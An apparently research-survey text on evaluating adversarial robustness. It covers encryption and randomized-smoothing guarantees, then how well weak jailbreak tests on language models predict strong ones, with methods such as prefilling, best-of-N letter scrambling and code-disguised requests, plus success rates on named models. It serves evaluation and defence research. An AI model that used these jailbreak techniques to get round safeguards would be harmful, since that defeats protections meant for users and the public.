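Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, found that no number of decryptions after the attacker sees the target can replace one before it, and no number before can replace one after. An attacker with only early access therefore can't be ranked against one with only late access.

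### Making altered ciphertexts useless

Fujisaki and Okamoto (1999), in *Secure Integration of Asymmetric and Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, showed how to repair such schemes. Their method starts from a public-key scheme that can be very weak, as long as an attacker can't completely recover a random message from its ciphertext. It also uses an ordinary cipher, in which sender and recipient share a key, and two hash functions $G$ and $H$. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking output, but always gives the same output for the same input.

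Public-key encryption normally uses fresh random numbers, so that the same message gives a different ciphertext each time. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random string $\sigma$ and computes

$$c_1=E_{pk}\big(\sigma;\,H(\sigma,m)\big),\qquad c_2=E^{\mathrm{sym}}_{G(\sigma)}(m).$$

The first part encrypts $\sigma$ with the public key, but uses $H(\sigma,m)$ in place of the random numbers. The second part encrypts the message with the ordinary cipher, using $G(\sigma)$ as the key.

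The recipient decrypts $c_1$ to get $\sigma$, computes the key $G(\sigma)$, and decrypts $c_2$ to get $m$. The recipient then encrypts $\sigma$ again, using $H(\sigma,m)$, and rejects the whole ciphertext unless the result equals $c_1$.

This check defeats the attack on the ignored bit. The bit was one of the scheme's random choices, so $H(\sigma,m)$ now determines its correct value. If the attacker flips it, the recipient's copy of $c_1$ won't match, and the attacker gets a rejection instead of the message.

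More generally, except for a tiny chance of success by luck, an attacker has to compute $H(\sigma,m)$ to create a ciphertext that passes the check, which requires already knowing $m$. The proof makes this precise with a program that answers the attacker's decryption requests without the private key, by searching a record of the attacker's inputs to the hash functions. The attacker could have run this program alone, so access to decryptions adds almost nothing.

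The extra encryption makes decryption slower, and some security is also lost in the proof. In the simplest version, the ordinary cipher just combines $G(\sigma)$ with the message bit by bit. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be an attacker's best chance of recovering a random message from the original scheme. If an attacker on the new scheme computes $q$ hashes, the attacker's advantage in the guessing game (twice the amount by which the success rate exceeds 50%) is at most about

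$$2q\,\varepsilon_1,$$

leaving out terms that are normally negligible. Suppose $\varepsilon_1$ is $2^{-100}$ and the attacker can compute $2^{60}$ hashes. The advantage is then at most $2^{-39}$, or about one in 550 billion. That is still very small, but the guarantee is $2^{61}$ times weaker than the one for the original scheme, so the original needs plenty of security to spare.

The proof also treats $G$ and $H$ as perfectly random functions, an assumption cryptographers call the random-oracle model, but real hash functions are fixed programs that anyone can read. It covers only attackers who interact with the scheme in the ways it describes. An attacker who measures how long the recipient takes to reject a ciphertext may learn something that the guessing game leaves out.

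According to an evaluation by the cryptography company PQShield (2026), a form of this method underlies ML-KEM, the key-exchange scheme that the US government standardised in August 2024 to protect against quantum computers. PQShield examines leaks through side channels, such as timing, separately from the scheme's provable security. ML-KEM very rarely fails to decrypt an honestly generated ciphertext, with a probability between $2^{-174}$ and $2^{-139}$. Fujisaki and Okamoto's original definitions assumed that this never happened, so ML-KEM depends on later versions of the proof.

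### From random noise to the worst small change

Many classifiers cope well with random noise, but this is usually poor evidence that they can withstand an attacker, who can search for the rare changes that do harm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) nevertheless shows how to turn reliability under noise into a guarantee against every change up to a certain size.

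They don't give this guarantee for the original classifier $f$. They use it to build a new one, $g$. To classify an image $x$, the new classifier adds random noise to every value in the image, asks $f$ for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+z)=c\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is normally distributed, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common label. If $p$ is above one half, $g$ gives that same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

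$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. It falls to 0.64 if $p$ is 0.9, and to 0.13 if $p$ is 0.6. (A slightly more general formula gives a larger radius when the probability of the second most common label is known to be below $1-p$.)

To see why this works, think of the noisy copies of $x$ as a cloud centred on $x$. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud by $\delta$, but if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A label that is very common in one must therefore be fairly common in the other. The worst case is a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and for that classifier the label's probability after the change is

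$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, a change of length 1 can lower the label's probability from 99% to 63% at worst, so the prediction stays the same. A change of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

The attacker in this theorem may know everything, including the parameters of $f$ and the distribution of the noise. The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so gradient masking can't make the guarantee look better than it is. The radius is the largest possible, because for any longer change there is some $f$ with the same probabilities under noise for which $g$ would give a different label.

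Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from noisy copies, with a small chance that the estimate is too high. Even if $f$ gives every copy of an image the same label, the system has to run the network on 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99.

Noise also destroys detail that the classifier needs. The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at the best of their noise levels for each radius. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of images that $g$ labels correctly with a guarantee that extends at least to that radius.

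| Radius | Accuracy with no attack | Guaranteed accuracy | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These figures are from 2019, when smoothing was the only provably robust method that had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. They illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and security, not the performance of current systems.

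An attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change one pixel value from fully dark to fully bright, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. Uesato and colleagues' ImageNet tests allowed changes of up to two levels in every value. In a 224-by-224 colour image, changing every value by two levels produces a Euclidean distance of about 3.0, and at that distance the guarantee covers only 12% of images.

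Normally distributed noise protects equally in all directions, so it isn't suited to defending against an attacker who may change every value slightly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes attempts to guarantee security within regions of other shapes by using other kinds of noise, and several negative results about what smoothing can achieve. Smoothing also doesn't protect against changes that look small to a person but are large in Euclidean distance, such as tilting the picture.

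### Whether an unaware attacker is enough to start from

In all three cases the designer has to change the system before the stronger guarantee holds. The original can remain completely insecure, like the scheme with the ignored bit. The proofs therefore don't cover an unmodified defence, but they might help someone who has tested a defence against an unaware attacker and is willing to modify it, depending on what the proofs require them to establish about the weaker attacker.

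| Setting | What the designer must establish first | What the weaker adversary knows |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | The algorithm works for every distribution the adversary could choose | The algorithm and the true distribution, but not the sample |
| Fujisaki–Okamoto | No attacker with realistic computing time can recover a random message | The whole scheme and the public key, but not the private key |
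| Smoothing | The classifier usually gives one label across the whole distribution of noise | Nothing, because the changes are random |

The sample-oblivious adversary may know the defence but doesn't know the data. Suppose an algorithm averages measurements that should all be close to 0, but first discards any that equal 1,000, because a known attack program inserts that value. An adversary who has never heard of the algorithm runs the program, corrupts 1% of the measurements, and has no effect. An adversary who knows the algorithm inserts 1,001 instead and shifts the average by about 10. Neither adversary needs to look at the sample. Subsampling doesn't help, because on average 1% of the points in a random subsample will also be 1,001. Blanc and Valiant's theorem would apply only if the algorithm already withstood every corruption within the adversary's budget.

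The encryption proof also needs more than a failed attack. It converts any successful attacker on the new scheme into a successful attacker on the original. The resulting attacker could be a program nobody has ever run, so knowing only that one particular program failed to break the original scheme creates no contradiction and doesn't prove the new scheme secure.

Smoothing comes closest to what a designer would want. Random noise does not depend on the classifier or any defence, yet the guarantee holds against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The same argument does not work if the noise is replaced with the output of a standard attack program, so catching 99% of that output does not prove that a detector is secure against every small change.

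The argument fails for an attack program because it relies on overlapping clouds of images. Adding noise to an image and to a slightly altered copy produces mostly the same pictures, so a high success rate for $f$ on one cloud limits how low its rate on the other can be. An attack program run on the two images may produce no pictures in common, and then its failure on the first is no evidence that it will fail on the second. Smoothing does not find or remove the images that fool $f$, either. There can be many close to $x$, and an informed attacker could find one. The guarantee holds because $g$ takes a vote over the whole cloud, and such images are a minority of it.

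## Whether results against weak attacks predict results against strong ones

Passing a weak test doesn't prove that a system will withstand a stronger attacker, but it may help predict the outcome. If most systems that do well on weak tests also do well on strong ones, a good result on a weak test is a reason to expect one on a strong test.

Tests with weak attacks seem to be much better at predicting which of two systems a strong attacker will find easier to break than at predicting how often that attacker will succeed. A company choosing between two models may need only the first prediction, but one deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a strong attacker will succeed on, for example, 5% or 90% of requests.

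### Ranking models with plain requests

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tried to replace compute-heavy jailbreak tests with ones that need less compute. They used 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. Their compute-heavy test combined six published attacks, including PAIR, a gradient attack and a collection of human-written templates, to produce 727 candidate prompts per request. The combined attack counted as successful if any candidate drew a response that two automated judges both classified as harmful.

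They compared the results of the full set of attacks with those of three faster ones. Direct prompting sends the harmful request once, unchanged. Prefilling also supplies the opening words of the model's reply, so that it seems to have agreed already. The embedding-space attack needs white-box access and alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, even if they no longer correspond to real text. On one high-end processor, the full set took 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding-space attack about five, and the other two about one each. At that rate, 300 requests take six days with the full set and five minutes with direct prompting.

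Direct prompting ranked models from six families in almost the same order as the full set of attacks did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.94. For the other two weak attacks, it was 0.79 and 0.90. Kendall's $\tau$, another measure of agreement, was 0.83 for direct prompting, which means that direct prompting put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as the full set did.

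But direct prompting was a very weak attack. It usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. Its success rate also did not predict the full set's well. Among variants of Llama-3-8B, the linear correlation between the two was only 0.62.

### Why the order can survive when the level does not

Suppose some models are generally more likely than others to comply with harmful requests, and both weak and strong attacks succeed more often on the more compliant models. The models will then rank in the same order under both attacks, even if the success rates are very different.

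As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 727 candidates works independently with probability $p$. The whole set then succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{727},$$

which is 52% if $p$ is 0.1%, 89% if $p$ is 0.3% and 99.9% if $p$ is 1%. Two models less than one point apart on a single attempt can be 48 points apart on the full test. Real candidates are neither independent nor equally good, so this formula can't convert one score into the other. To predict a level, an evaluator has to run the strong attack on some similar models first and see how the two scores are related.

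The weak test also needs enough requests. A model that answers 2% of plain harmful requests has a 36% chance of refusing all 50 in a random sample, which would make it look the same as a model that never answers any. With 300 requests, the chance is 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting ranked models better than the other low-compute attacks with 50 or more requests, but the embedding-space attack did better with fewer. They expect safer models to require more requests. If a model answers only one plain request in 1,000, even a test with 300 will usually get only refusals.

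There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.94. The models were small, mostly under 10 billion parameters, and about a third were versions of one Llama model that Beyer and colleagues had trained for different numbers of steps. None had a separate detector. As far as the paper shows, nobody had tuned any of them to pass the low-compute test, apart from the usual safety training, which does teach models to refuse plain requests.

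The "strong" test also used standard attacks with their recommended settings. Beyer and colleagues included models trained with Circuit Breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues later beat every time with an adapted attack. If a stronger attack succeeds on every request for every model, the models all score the same and there is no ranking to predict.

### A check on newer models

In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, some much larger and newer, with 100 harmful requests and 16 black-box attacks. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

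| Model | Plain request | Average of 16 attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 11.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 9.2% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 38.9% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 44.0% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 29.5% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 49.2% | 91% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26% | 46.1% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 39.4% | 90% |
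| Yi-1.5-6B | 52% | 46.4% | 85% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 71% |

The Spearman correlation between results on plain requests and results under the average attack is about 0.6, but for the strongest attack it is only about 0.3. The plain results identified the three models least vulnerable to the strongest attack, but they were weak predictors of how the other eight ranked.

Ministral-8B is a large part of the reason the correlation is low. It answered more than half of the plain requests, but attacks made it less likely to give a harmful answer. Hong and colleagues found that small models often failed to understand requests rewritten as code, reversed text or ASCII art, so a low attack success rate can mean that a model is not capable enough to follow the attack. Without Ministral, the correlation rises to about 0.8 for the average attack but is still only about 0.4 for the strongest.

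This check is rough. It covers only 11 models, and Hong and colleagues chose half of the requests because models often answered them and half because models rarely did. They also measured the strongest single attack, while Beyer and colleagues measured a combination of six. Still, one probably could not have predicted the success rates under attack from the results on plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one plain request in 100, and the strongest attack succeeded on 68.

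### Choosing a defence for its score

Beyer and colleagues suggest using a low-compute test to choose the most robust version of a model during training. This is riskier than using the test to compare finished models, because a correlation between two scores describes a particular group of systems. Selecting or tuning systems for one of those scores produces a different group, in which the correlation may not hold.

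Write a system's weak-test score as $W=G+E$, where $G$ is robustness that also helps against a strong attacker and $E$ is anything that helps only on the weak test. If the two vary independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_E$, the correlation between the weak score and real robustness is

$$\mathrm{corr}(W,G)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_E^2/\sigma_G^2}}.$$

When $\sigma_E$ is 0.36 times $\sigma_G$, the correlation is 0.94. If designers try many tricks for doing well on the weak test, and $\sigma_E$ rises to three times $\sigma_G$, the correlation drops to 0.32 and the highest scores mostly go to the systems with the best tricks. In an extreme case, a filter that blocks only exact copies of the 300 test requests would get a perfect score under direct prompting and do very little against attacks that rewrite the requests.

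Even an honest designer who tests 50 versions of a filter on the same file of old jailbreaks and keeps the best one is partly selecting for whatever happens to suit that file.

Looking only at the top scorers weakens the correlation, even without any tuning. If both scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.94, the correlation among the systems in the top 5% on the weak test is about 0.72, because those systems differ much less in real robustness. This weaker correlation is the relevant one for a designer choosing between defences that all did very well on a weak test.

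Published defences have usually been through this kind of selection. PixelDefend was more robust than adversarial training under the earlier attacks but less robust under stronger ones, and most of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had near-perfect scores on weaker tests. The problem is especially bad for detectors, such as Grosse's and Metzen's, that were trained on the output of one attack program.

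Some evidence, however, suggests that training a model to be safer doesn't necessarily make direct prompting an unreliable test. When Beyer and colleagues applied Circuit Breakers training for different numbers of steps, direct prompting still ranked the resulting models well. But they didn't train on the test score, and they checked the ranking only against generic attacks.

### From a few attempts to many

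Predicting levels is more feasible when the strong attack is the weak one repeated many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the letters and capitalisation of a harmful request until some version worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 plain requests, but 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. If $s_N$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ attempts, the results roughly followed a power law,

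$$-\log s_N=aN^{-b}.$$

Hughes and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains how repeated attempts produce power-law curves. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially as $N$ grows. The average over many requests falls more slowly because the attacker soon breaks the easy requests and is left with the hard ones.

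Allowing more attempts can change which of two systems is more robust. Suppose each attempt against system A succeeds 2% of the time, whatever the request. Against system B, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time for half of the requests and 0.01% of the time for the other half. With one attempt per request, the attacker succeeds on 2% of requests to A and 5% of requests to B. With 500 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on nearly 100% of requests to A and 52% of requests to B.

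Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $p$ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

$$1-s_N\approx(1-s_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts tested and $\alpha$ depends on how many requests are very hard. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000.

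The test covered 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on results from 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method that used each request's observed success rate was off by 12.04 points, because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but were ahead by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

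In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran a harder test on two small Qwen models, fitting several formulas to results from at most 100 attempts and using them to predict results at up to 10,000. The test measured errors in the predicted share of requests for which every attempt failed.

| Formula | Range of errors, as a factor |
|---|---|
| Fixed power law | 1.4 to 20 |
| Beta distribution | 1.3 to 1.9 |
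| Biroli's | 1.05 to 1.2 |

Biroli's formula assumes that the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve. The exponent of the power law then keeps growing with the number of attempts, and in the data it grew from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Extrapolating with a fixed exponent therefore overestimates a model's safety, which may be why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were sometimes too low.

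Researchers still disagree somewhat about the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that prompt injection changes the growth in success from polynomial to exponential. Biroli suspects that an exponential stretch can result from a small test set, because once attacks have broken every request but the hardest, the average follows that one. This explains Biroli's own data but may not explain Halder and colleagues'. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* covers four kinds of attack and proposes a curve that rises with the attacker's computing power and then levels off.

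Automated judges make the measured success rates even less certain. When people checked responses that Biroli's two judges had flagged as harmful, they agreed with only 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of the other's. Hong and colleagues gave one judge the same saved responses twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attack prompt, and the measured success rate differed by 71 to 87 points.

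More fundamentally, these formulas predict only what happens when an attacker repeats the same random procedure. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the number of attempts matters only if the attempts differ, which they don't if both the prompt and the model's response are fixed. Biroli's model does not cover attacks such as PAIR, which use earlier failures to refine later attempts. Even an accurate forecast for 10,000 random misspellings does not predict how often an attacker who has studied the defence will succeed.

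### Forecasting rare failures

A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each test query will draw a particular harmful output, even if it hasn't done so yet. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high the highest will be in a larger set. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that

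$$-\log p_n=c\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, and fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous test queries.

For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of producing harmful output, and the one-in-1,000 query about 1 in 150. The natural logarithm of the probability has halved from −10 to −5. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the one-in-10,000 query will produce harmful output 8% of the time and the one-in-100,000 query 29% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore produce no harmful output and still give clear warning of failures at larger scale.

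Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on all the queries.

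They assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may. The method can therefore reveal a danger that comes from the number of queries alone, but a low forecast gives little reassurance about attackers who change their approach when it fails.

### From less capable attackers to more capable ones

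Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had language models attack other language models, in more than 500 pairings of attacker and target. They found that success depended on the gap in capability between the two. Let $\delta$ be the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, minus the target's, with both scores converted to log-odds. For a typical target, the success rate $s$ followed

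$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time. If the target scores 50%, an attacker that scores 73% succeeds 72% of the time, and one that scores 27% succeeds 7% of the time. A developer who measures a 7% success rate with the weaker attacker can expect the success rate to rise as better attackers appear, even if the target stays the same.

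Four early Llama models with heavy safety tuning didn't fit the curve, another case where extra safety work changed the relationship a forecast would rely on.

An attacker's success also depends on more than its capability. Kurakin and colleagues, whose strongest attacking model broke a defender that three weaker ones could not, believe that skill at prompt injection correlates with skill at other kinds of hacking. But Hong and colleagues found that a weaker model did better in ABJAttack, an attack in which an assistant model helps write the prompts. Against Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Vicuna-13B, an old model with little training to refuse, and 42% of the time with GPT-5.2. Excluding the 14% of requests that GPT-5.2 refused to help with, its success rate was still only 49%.

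### Attack rankings that change from model to model

Hong and colleagues found that no single attack was the strongest on every model, so an evaluator can't run one attack and be fairly confident about the others. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, was the strongest on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. DRA, which hides a request in pieces for the model to reassemble, was the strongest on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. GPTFUZZER, which searches through variations on existing jailbreaks, was the strongest of the 16 attacks on GPT-5.2 and on all five small open models. Most attacks that only rewrite the request in a fixed way had almost no success on GPT-5.2, so an evaluator who used only those would have missed GPTFUZZER's 41.8% success rate.

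Rankings of whole categories of attack were no more reliable. On the hosted models, attacks that rewrite the request appeared 2.3 points better than the alternatives, but were 1.7 points worse after Hong and colleagues left out CodeChameleon. On the small open models, attacks that use another language model to search for prompts went from 3.9 points ahead to 2.0 points behind without GPTFUZZER.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attacks and five defences in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. They report that conclusions based on success rates alone often change when other measures are considered, such as whether an attack still works when repeated.

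Even different settings of one attack succeed on different requests. According to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single configuration of PAIR fails on some requests where other configurations succeed. In Hong and colleagues' test of ABJAttack, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests with the best of four assistant models, but an attacker who could use whichever assistant worked would have succeeded on 88%.

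## Whether testing against a weak attacker is worth doing

Researchers disagree about whether to test a defence against an attacker who doesn't know that it exists. Some reject such tests outright. Others use them as a quick first check, or argue that they resemble most of the attacks a real system will face.

### The case against the zero-knowledge test

In their 2019 advice on evaluation, Carlini and colleagues write that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call stopping one an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no reason to expect success against other attacks. They also comment on the test that Carlini and Wagner had run two years earlier, which was there only to show that some detectors failed even against an attacker this weak. Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made this explicit, and the 2019 paper asks researchers not to cite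 their work in support of the zero-knowledge threat model. (Carlini is an author of both papers.)

The 2017 paper named the unaware attacker, listed it alongside the informed ones, and reported detection rates such as 98.5% for Grosse's detector. A reader could therefore mistake resistance to this attacker for a modest but respectable level of security.

Researchers continued to test against zero-knowledge attackers after the warning. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that combines the answers of many image classifiers, each trained on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or compression. It tests five versions of the defence on MNIST against nine zero-knowledge attacks, each at five strengths. For every attack, at least one of the five versions had the lowest error rate of all the defences compared, and improvements over the undefended network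 ranged from 8% to 96%.

They also tested informed attackers and reported those results separately, but used only ten sets of images, all made with the one-step method that produced the altered panda. The defence's error rate was 10% to 20% lower than the undefended network's on most of them, and no lower on the weakest set. Most of the work therefore dealt with the zero-knowledge attacker, against whom a good result means least, although the stated aim was a defence that is robust against any adversary. The zero-knowledge results also slightly overstate the defence's performance, because a defender has to choose one of the five versions before the attack and can't switch to whichever does best.

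"No justification" seems too strong if it means nobody should run these attacks. Carlini and colleagues themselves call defending against non-adaptive attacks necessary, so a failure can rule a defence out. The objection is more convincing as a warning against designing a defence to stop only attackers who are unaware of it. Even then, it doesn't exclude every weak attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept that a paper about a particular spam filter may assume that spammers have no direct access to the model. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, though, and reject a defence that relies on nobody knowing how it works.

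### A cheap way to reject a defence

A failed weak test can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose the weak test costs $c_W$, a proper adaptive evaluation costs $c_S$, and a share $f$ of defences fail the weak test. Running the weak test first then costs

$$c_W+(1-f)\,c_S$$

per defence on average, which is less than $c_S$ whenever $f>c_W/c_S$. If the weak test takes an hour and the adaptive evaluation takes a 40-hour week, the weak test is worth running first as long as more than one defence in 40 fails it.

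Failing against a weak attacker is grounds for rejecting a defence only if the test was run correctly. A bug like the one in the first report on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence can make a defence fail a test it should have passed.

After a pass, an evaluator may report how often the attack succeeded and how precisely the test measured this. If an attack fails on all $n$ randomly chosen images, the highest success rate $s$ still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

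$$(1-s)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so } s\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 images the bound is about 1%, and with 30,000 it is about 0.01%. But the bound applies only to the same attack program, run with the same settings on more images of the same kind.

Software security has the same problem. A patch may stop the exploit that revealed a flaw but not the next one. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) therefore includes an experiment in which AI agents make further attacks on programs that a defender has modified.

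### What real attackers do

The strongest argument for taking weak attackers seriously is that there may be many of them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) trace *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* to a 2022 research seminar that opened with K. Grosse's extensive survey of machine-learning practitioners. They summarise the practitioners' attitude to security with the question "Why do so?" Seminar participants from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". This shows that practitioners weren't very worried, but that could be because they hadn't noticed the attacks.

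Apruzzese and colleagues therefore looked for attacks directly. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The pages in a small sample of the rest used evasion techniques known for decades.

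This evidence may miss successful gradient attacks. The 9,000 pages were the ones near the detector's decision boundary, and an attacker with a good gradient method could push a page so far past the boundary that the detector passed it with high confidence and nobody looked at it again. An incident database likewise contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their answer. Their evidence is more than four years old and concerns phishing and image-style attacks more than language models.

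Other papers reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to attack it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders don't have the models' gradients and the systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries.

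However, an attacker who computes no gradients may still know about the defence. Someone who edits a phishing page until it gets through a filter is adapting to that filter. Apruzzese and colleagues' own example is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. They had no access to the model, but they knew they were facing a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could instead search by making random changes, as Square Attack does.

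The evidence supports testing with simple methods and black-box access, but it gives much less support to assuming that attackers don't know a defence exists.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue from cost. An attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, so a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge has some value, because such attackers are more common. Google's phishing detector is a possible example. According to Miao et al. (2023), it produced more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, although a published evasion technique still worked on one of its two classifiers. (A page has to get past both.)

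Testing against a weak attacker is worth more when harm builds up gradually than when it comes from a single success. Suppose 1,000 people attack a system, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of knowing how to get past its filter. The filter stops about 995 of them, which is excellent if the attacks are spam. But if one success would reveal a secret, the chance that the secret stays safe is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%.

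### How long attackers stay unaware

The share of attackers who can get past a filter is unlikely to stay at 0.5%. An attacker who keeps failing has reason to suspect a defence and look for a way around it. Cornelius (2019), in *The Efficacy of Shield under Different Threat Models*, argues that so few defences are known that an attacker could try countermeasures to each in turn. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, responding to the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, write that "real attackers will compute gradients after all". They cite earlier work in which attackers used some of their queries to identify how a system processed its inputs, then bypassed that processing.

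Not every attacker has to repeat this work. Carlini and colleagues mention Metasploit, a tool that comes with ready-made exploits for many common software flaws. Once someone has packaged a bypass this way, people who couldn't have discovered it themselves can use it.

A weak defence may still be worth having until attackers learn to bypass it. If a bypass takes 60 days to spread, a filter that stops 900 fraudulent messages a day will have stopped 54,000 by then. But a zero-knowledge test measures only the daily figure. To estimate the total benefit, the defender also needs to know how many attackers will learn of the defence, how soon, and how well the defence works against them.

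### Hiding some of the models

A defender who expects attackers to learn the design could try to hide only the parameters. Cornelius tested this approach on SHIELD, a defence for image classifiers. SHIELD retrains a network on JPEG-compressed images at four compression levels, which gives four models. It compresses different parts of each incoming image by random amounts, and the models vote on the label. Its designers had reported a 17% drop in accuracy under a static attack by someone unaware of the defence.

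Cornelius's attacker knew about the compression but not its exact levels, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker either had the parameters of some of the models or had none and used a public network of the same design. The table gives results from the first version of the study for 1,000 ImageNet images, on which SHIELD's accuracy without an attack was 62.8%. The many-step attack is PGD, and the target for both attacks was the label to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability.

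| Models the attacker had | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under many-step attack | Many-step attack got its chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 39.4% | 1.0% |
| One of four | 10.3% to 12.8% | 26.3% to 29.2% | 24.0% to 30.6% |
| Three of four | 4.4% to 4.9% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 99.0% to 99.4% |
| All four | 3.5% | 0.2% | 99.4% |

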